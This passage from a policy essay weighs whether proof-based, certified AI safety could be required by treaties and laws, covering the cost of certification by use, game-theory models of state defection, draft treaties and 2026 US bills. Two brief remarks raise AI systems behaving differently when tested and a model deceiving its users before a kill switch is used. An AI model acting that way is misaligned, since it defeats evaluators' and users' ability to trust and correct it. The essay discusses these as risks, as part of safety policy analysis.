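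The strength of this objection depends on what the proof has to cover. Proving that a robot arm never enters a space occupied by a worker is much like the warehouse example. Proving that every robot leaves the factory with approved software mostly requires software fingerprints and secure hardware. Proving that the robots will do no harm over the next ten years would require a model of every home and workplace where they are used. A treaty could reasonably require the first two guarantees. If it also required the third, certified factories would probably never open, leaving the market to uncertified ones.

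The reviewer also doubted that governments would pay the tax even if the technical side worked.

### Where a certificate is worth having

The size of the tax varies so much between uses that a single figure for "certified AI" would mean little.

| Use | What a proof could cover | Likely tax |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Whether the code carries out an exactly defined calculation | Small or negative |
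| Firmware, the built-in software of a device | Whether programs stay isolated and only authorised users gain access | Small and falling |
| Grid control | Whether voltage and frequency stay within limits, according to a world model | Moderate at first, then small |
| Open-ended research | Individual results that a computer can check, such as theorems | Small in mathematics, large in most other fields |
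| Persuasion | Very little, because nobody has a formal definition of harmful influence | Prohibitive |
| General assistance | The software around the AI, but not most of its advice | Large |

In the first three uses, customers already care about reliability. Galois cites HACL\*, a verified cryptographic library that is fast enough for practical use. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* recommends proofs for components such as memory isolation and access control.

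Grid control is also attractive because a grid operator may be unwilling to hand control to any neural network that lacks a guarantee. The certified system would then compete with the existing controller or a human operator rather than with uncertified AI. Ammann warns that society will miss out on useful AI applications because people cannot trust them. If AI would go unused without a certificate, even a slow and cautious certified system can be an improvement.

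Dalrymple's thesis contrasts such applications with entertainment, media, advertising and sales, where reliability matters less. An advertising company whose AI writes a bad slogan can discard it. It would gain almost nothing from a proof and lose a great deal if a gatekeeper held back every sentence that might influence someone.

Some kinds of research are easier to certify than others. Checking an AI's proof of a theorem takes very little time and requires no world model. But nobody can specify in advance everything that would make a biology experiment or a new AI training method safe, and those are also fields in which governments most want to be ahead. Certified systems are therefore likely to do well without a treaty in areas like power grids, and to need one most in fields like biology and AI research, where they are least able to compete.

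### An illustrative model of one state's choice

A simple model shows how far certified systems can lag behind uncertified ones before a state breaks a treaty. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

Suppose a state would gain 30 by using an uncertified AI system in place of a certified one. This is the tax it avoids: 5 for the world model and specification, 2 for the proof, 3 for slower operation and 20 for refused tasks. If the state cheats, it has a 50% chance of getting caught and paying a penalty of 40, so the expected penalty is 20. It also expects to lose 5 from accidents that the certified system would have prevented. The state complies if:

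gain from defecting < expected penalty + own expected accident loss

Here the gain is 30 and the total on the right is 25, so the state defects. If the gain falls to 20, the state complies.

Making proofs free would lower the gain only from 30 to 28, which is not enough to change its decision. Halving the losses from refused tasks would lower the gain to 20. If real costs are split similarly, the recent fall in the price of proofs matters less than progress on world models, because better models let a verifier approve more of the useful actions.

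Better inspections could have the same effect. If inspectors had a 65% chance of catching the state, the expected penalty would rise to 26 and the total to 31, so the state would comply even with a gain of 30.

Without a treaty there is no penalty, and only the accident loss of 5 holds the state back. This gives three cases:

| Gain from using uncertified AI | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 5 | The state uses certified AI with or without a treaty |
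| Between 5 and 25 | The state uses certified AI only if a treaty penalises the alternative |
| Above 25 | The state breaks the treaty |

The accident loss is small partly because a state counts only its own losses. Suppose the uncertified system would cause expected accident losses of 50 worldwide. A government that counted all of these losses would never defect, but this one ignores the 45 that would fall on other countries. Kleppmann made the same point about companies whose bugs mainly hurt their users.

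### When the choice depends on a rival

The gain from defecting also depends on what other states do. An appendix to Dalrymple's thesis models two powers that each choose between a safe design and mainstream AI. A power scores 1 if it wins the race with mainstream AI and there is no accident, and 0 if there is a catastrophic accident. The table gives the choosing power's average score.

| | Rival chooses the safe design | Rival chooses mainstream AI |
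|---|---|---|
| Choose the safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Choose mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Dalrymple assumed that mainstream AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 0.6% for the safe design. Dalrymple also assumed that a power using the safe design against a mainstream rival has a 5% chance of winning, and that a power that loses to mainstream AI keeps a tenth of the value. The final assumption is that the safe design yields about 17% of what mainstream AI could for ten years, after which the danger has passed and the full benefits arrive.

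With these numbers, each power does best by copying the other. If the rival uses the safe design, a power scores 0.66 by doing the same and 0.51 with mainstream AI. If the rival uses mainstream AI, a power scores 0.28 by doing the same and 0.08 with the safe design. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate. Neither side needs the threat of a penalty to keep to the safe design, but each has to be at least 57% sure that the other will keep to it too. Certificates and inspections could provide that confidence.

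The result is sensitive to the length of the delay. If the safe design earned nothing for the ten years, it would still be the better reply to a rival using a safe design, by 0.59 to 0.50. If the delay were twenty years, with the same 17% yield, mainstream AI would be the better reply, by 0.50 to 0.46. This supports Kolly and Segerie's concern about time.

It is even more sensitive to the risk of catastrophe. Dalrymple chose the 50% figure as the least confident assumption rather than estimating it from evidence. If leaders believe the risk is below about 34%, mainstream AI becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which both powers would be better off with the safe design but each has a reason to abandon it. Confidence in the other side no longer helps, so the treaty needs penalties again.

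### If only some states join

The single state whose gain from defecting has fallen to 20 complies as long as it is a member of the treaty. A state outside the treaty faces no penalty, and the same gain of 20 exceeds its accident loss of 5, so it uses uncertified AI.

That can lead the members to abandon the treaty too. If the outsider's companies start to take their markets, or its armed forces start to overtake theirs, the members lose more by staying with certified systems. Once a member's gain from defecting rises from 20 to 26, it exceeds the 25 that had deterred the member. A treaty that was stable among its members can therefore collapse even if no member cheated first.

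The members could penalize states that stay outside, for example by refusing to sell them advanced chips. In the model, restrictions that took 16 from the outsider would bring its total loss to 21, which is more than its gain of 20. This works only if the members control something the outsider cannot easily replace. They could also give the outsider their verification tools and world models, which would reduce the tax it faces.

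How much a country outside the treaty matters depends on what the treaty covers. If two neighbours agree to use only certified controllers on their shared grid, they lose almost nothing when a distant country runs its own grid less carefully, so two members may be enough. An agreement to use only certified AI for scientific research would be much more fragile, because a single capable outsider could take the lead in every field where the restriction slowed members down.

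## Do treaty proposals and draft laws leave room for certified designs?

Governments could offset the safety tax by requiring certificates, or by giving certified systems easier access to the market. Few treaty drafts and bills so far would do either. Most rely on tests, audits, the judgement of officials and limits on computing power, though a developer could usually submit a proof as extra evidence. The main exceptions come from Max Tegmark and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, two founders of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

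### A halt that ends when two governments agree

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has published a full draft treaty with commentary. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. The draft restricts training by the number of operations it takes:

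- Above 10^24 operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train a system without permission.

Sixteen NVIDIA H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in two years. For a run between the two limits, the developer would report the planned amount of computation in advance, and inspectors would check the techniques. The coalition's technical body could then examine the model during and after training, and pause a run that showed worrying capabilities or behaviour. It would decide based on monitoring and evaluations, so the developer would not have to prove anything. Scher and colleagues would prefer to base the limits on what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably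 predict that before training.

The draft's articles set no test for ending the halt. The commentary suggests some conditions, including a field of alignment research with years of success, "an established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored development project. A safety proof might help create that consensus, but it would not end the halt by itself.

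An Executive Council would make the decision. It would act only by consensus, and its only members at first would be the United States and China. Either country could therefore keep the halt in place, even if the other's scientists produced a valid proof that a new system was safe.

The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which spreads this power more widely. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, and none has a veto. Exempting a particular activity takes a two-thirds vote, but raising the training limit for everyone takes only a simple majority of those voting, once the head of the treaty's agency has proposed it.

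### Which certified designs could continue during the halt?

MIRI's draft lets the coalition's technical body exempt activities such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and others "deemed safe by the Director-General", even above the upper limit. Either council member can veto an exemption. The draft does not define "safe", so a certificate would fit most naturally into this exemption process. A developer with a proof about a narrow system could present it to the Director-General and both governments as concrete evidence.

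Many certified systems would not need an exemption. The neural network in the microgrid controller described earlier has roughly 50,000 weights, and training it probably took fewer than 10^15 operations, which is one ten-millionth of the level at which monitoring begins.

People could also keep using existing AI models to write proofs. But Scher and colleagues warn that if such models can do much of AI research, governments will have to control how people use them as well as how developers train new ones. In August 2025, they did not think it was clear that models could do this. The concern is more pressing now that AI does a growing share of the leading companies' research.

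The more ambitious designs would face greater obstacles. Bengio's Scientist AI depends on a new way of training a general predictor, so nobody could build a large version until the technical body added the method to its approved list. Tegmark's plan to extract a network's algorithms and run them as ordinary code could fall under the draft's research restrictions. These cover methods, including those outside machine learning, that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" for advanced AI. The technical body could ban such work or classify it as "controlled", which would allow it under monitoring.

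Formal verification has a clearer role in the monitoring itself. Under MIRI's draft, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms for AI chips, so that owners could use the chips more freely with fewer inspections. Proofs about permits and counters, like those described earlier, would suit this well, and the draft would create demand for them.

### Convincing a safety institute

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) proposes a treaty under which national AI safety institutes would examine every model above a computing threshold at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings. The institutes "should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk". If they are not, governments would have to make sure that development pauses.

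The institutes could also require a safety case showing that risks stay below "quantified levels". Scholefield and colleagues mention an American goal for nuclear reactors of keeping the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year, but they do not suggest a level for AI.

Engineers can calculate such a number without a proof because they know the parts and have records of how often they break. For example, if a reactor's main cooling fails once in 100 years, its backup fails one time in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail together about once in 100,000 years, which is within the goal. Showing from operating experience alone that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 per year would take about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident.

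Unlike a reactor engineer, the developer of a frontier system has no list of parts whose failures lead to deception or misuse, so its risk estimate would rest largely on expert opinion. Experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) called quantitative risk modelling best practice in safety-critical industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but recommended systematic qualitative methods "where quantitative approaches fail". For frontier AI, they could fail for most of the gravest risks. A guaranteed-safe design would allow a calculation more like the reactor engineer's, but only for uses that someone can model.

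Scholefield and colleagues cite AISI's view that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe, but they also point to research suggesting that safety cases may later include mathematical models and formal proofs. Their treaty could therefore accept a certificate without a change in wording.

Security rules may prevent a national institute from closely examining models developed in other countries, so the institutes would probably have to accept each other's results. The United States would then rely on the judgement of a Chinese institute, and China on that of an American one. A proof that both countries could check would reduce the need for that trust.

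### Guarantees as a condition for a licence

Aguirre's 2025 proposal for keeping AI under human control gives mathematical guarantees a much larger role. It sorts AI systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks with little supervision, in generality if it can do many kinds of task, and in intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best.

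| The system is strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk and use |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | A safety case that limits the risk of major harm, plus independent audits |
| All three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case *guaranteeing* a limit on the risk of major harm, plus specific safety features |

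Above 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 per second in use, Aguirre would prohibit a system altogether until governments agreed to lift the cap.

Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a numerical probability together with a reason to believe it. He cites the work of Dalrymple, Bengio, Tegmark and Omohundro as a way to obtain very strong guarantees. He expects AI to extend proofs from short programs to the software around an AI, and perhaps to the AI itself.

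Aguirre's proposal also gives developers two reasons to prove their systems safe. Developers of systems strong in all three qualities would be liable for any harm, even if they had not been negligent, but they could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system was provably safe or by producing a risk analysis in which the expected harm was negligible. An international agency could also raise the computing cap if it judged this safe, and Aguirre gives provable guarantees as an example of the standard it might apply. His proposal therefore offers a much more direct route from proof to permission than MIRI's draft does.

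The strictest requirement may now apply to products already in use, although Aguirre was writing mainly about systems that companies hoped to build. In its own version of the tiers, the Future of Life Institute (2025) put OpenAI's GPT-3 in Tier 1, because it was general but not very competent, and the newer o3 in Tier 2. The leading models of late 2026 also work on their own for long periods, so they would probably count as strong in all three qualities. A government that adopted Aguirre's rules today might have to take popular products off the market.

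### Tegmark's comparison with medicines

Tegmark would go further and make it a crime to offer artificial general intelligence (AGI) without a guarantee. In his talk on provably safe AI, he first proposes outlawing AGI without "provable safety bounds", then relaxes this to "quantitative safety bounds at least". He compares this to drug law, under which a company cannot sell a medicine without figures for how many people will suffer side effects.

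The comparison supports the weaker of his two standards, because drug companies get their figures from trials rather than proofs. Trials work for drugs because a molecule acts the same way whether or not anyone is studying it. An AI system may recognise a test and change its behaviour, which is a good reason to want stronger evidence than a trial, but there is no example in drug law of a regulator demanding it.

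Tegmark's rule also sets no maximum risk. A company that calculated a 20% chance of catastrophe would have a quantitative bound and could argue that it had complied. A workable law would have to set the highest acceptable risk and specify what evidence a developer needs to support its estimate.

### American bills and proposals in late 2026

Proposals before the US Congress have become much stronger during 2026, but they mostly give officials more power rather than raise the standard of evidence. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the emerging consensus on regulating frontier AI is that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, which are their own plans for managing risk.

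The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft (*Congress moves at tech pace*). That draft included a voluntary federal programme for testing models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

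One supporter, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, hopes for "a competitive market of independent verifiers", according to a press release published by Capitol Releases. By "verifiers" he means firms that assess AI developers, not the mathematical procedures in guaranteed-safe designs. Such firms could also check proofs, and might offer to if customers or insurers valued the proofs.

By December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in other ways:

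- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act requires government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It also lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

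Any of these measures could eventually make room for certificates. A regulator that has to approve each model could publish a list of properties it expects developers to prove, and a developer facing liability would have a financial reason to prove whatever it could. But these measures depend on evaluations and officials' judgement, which a rival government would have no particular reason to accept.

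The same is true of the plan from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. At the speed AI systems now write proofs, that might be long enough to verify some of the software that confines a model, but not the model itself, because nobody yet knows what to prove.

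Scher and colleagues outline a path to a pact between the United States and China that starts with a joint declaration and research on verification. The two countries would then exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems every year and notify each other before large training runs. Binding limits would come later. None of the early steps requires a proof of safety, which is consistent with ARIA's judgement that a timely consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely.

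### What Chinese and Western scientists have agreed

Scientists have asked for stronger evidence of safety than legislators have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior researchers from China and the West, including Bengio and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University. In Venice in September 2024, participants agreed that testing alone could not guarantee the safety of advanced systems. They called on developers to submit a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that their designs were safe. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants also called for a long-term shift towards AI that is safe by design.

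This shows that influential scientists in both countries support the general aim of guaranteed-safe AI. It does not commit them to formal proofs, since a quantitative analysis could resemble the reactor calculation, and it does not bind their governments. China's official AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025, relies mainly on risk classification, testing and technical safeguards. Chinese negotiators could support research on provable safety without contradicting the framework, but they would not be following an existing policy.

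### Is a demand for proof a goal or a ban?

Supporters of a proof requirement expect it to change what developers work on. A company that spends heavily on guarantees currently gains little advantage over one that doesn't. If only systems with a guarantee could be sold, the same research would give the company access to the market.

How well this works depends on whether developers think they can succeed. Suppose permission to sell a system is worth £50 billion to a company. If the company sees a 20% chance of producing an acceptable proof, it can justify spending up to £10 billion on the attempt. If it sees a 0.1% chance, it can justify only £50 million, and lobbying against the law may look like a better investment.

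For a broad claim such as "this model will not cause serious harm", the lower figure seems closer to the truth today, because nobody has a formal definition of the harm or an argument that a proof could follow. A law that required such a proof would therefore, in effect, ban the release of every frontier system.

Aguirre would not see this as a decisive objection. He hopes companies will avoid building systems strong in all three qualities until they can control such systems, and his rules leave them other ways to earn money. A developer could move a system into a tier with easier requirements by making it narrower or by having it give advice without acting on its own. The rule would then, in effect, temporarily ban one kind of AI and encourage companies to build others.

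Governments might weaken the requirement before it had either effect. Scholefield and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who wanted developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety and, ideally, to show how a system reaches its conclusions. Miotti and Wasil accepted that developers cannot yet do this, and suggested that regulators might use broader risk assessments instead. Tegmark makes a similar allowance with the words "at least", as does Aguirre by offering a risk analysis as an alternative. A company that can satisfy the law with an estimate has much less reason to look for a proof.

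Luca Righetti expects governments to need convincing evidence of danger before they will stop a company. He suggests experiments that would persuade almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts to make a biological weapon. Under that approach, a system that nobody can prove safe or dangerous stays on the market, whereas it would be kept off if developers had to prove safety. Much of the dispute over proof requirements is about whether it would be worse to allow a dangerous system or to block a safe one.

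A disguised ban could also create distrust between rival states, because a country behind in AI might suspect that the leader had chosen an impossible standard to preserve its lead. MIRI's draft is at least explicit that the parties are agreeing to stop.

One advantage of a proof requirement over an open-ended halt is that the parties can agree in advance on what would end the restriction. Under MIRI's draft, one government can refuse to resume development and never explain what would change its mind. If the parties had already agreed on a specification, a world model and a checker, either could show that it had met the condition. But a gap in the specification would then let a harmful system through automatically. A treaty could reduce this danger by requiring both a valid certificate and a fixed period in which the other side could object to a specific assumption.

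Legislators could also avoid treating safety as a single thing to prove. The features that Aguirre would require of the most powerful systems vary greatly in how far anyone can verify them:

- A kill switch that nobody can remove, and much of a system's cybersecurity, depend on fairly small pieces of software and hardware. Engineers can already prove useful properties of these.
- Resistance to malicious use is harder, because for current models the claim is often false.
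- Alignment with human values has no formal definition, so there is nothing yet to prove.

A law could set a deadline for proofs covering the kill switch and the software that isolates the model, and accept quantified estimates for the rest until better methods exist. This would give developers a goal they could reach, but the certificate would cover much less than Tegmark and Aguirre want. Even with a perfectly verified kill switch, a model could deceive its users for months before anyone saw a reason to use the switch.
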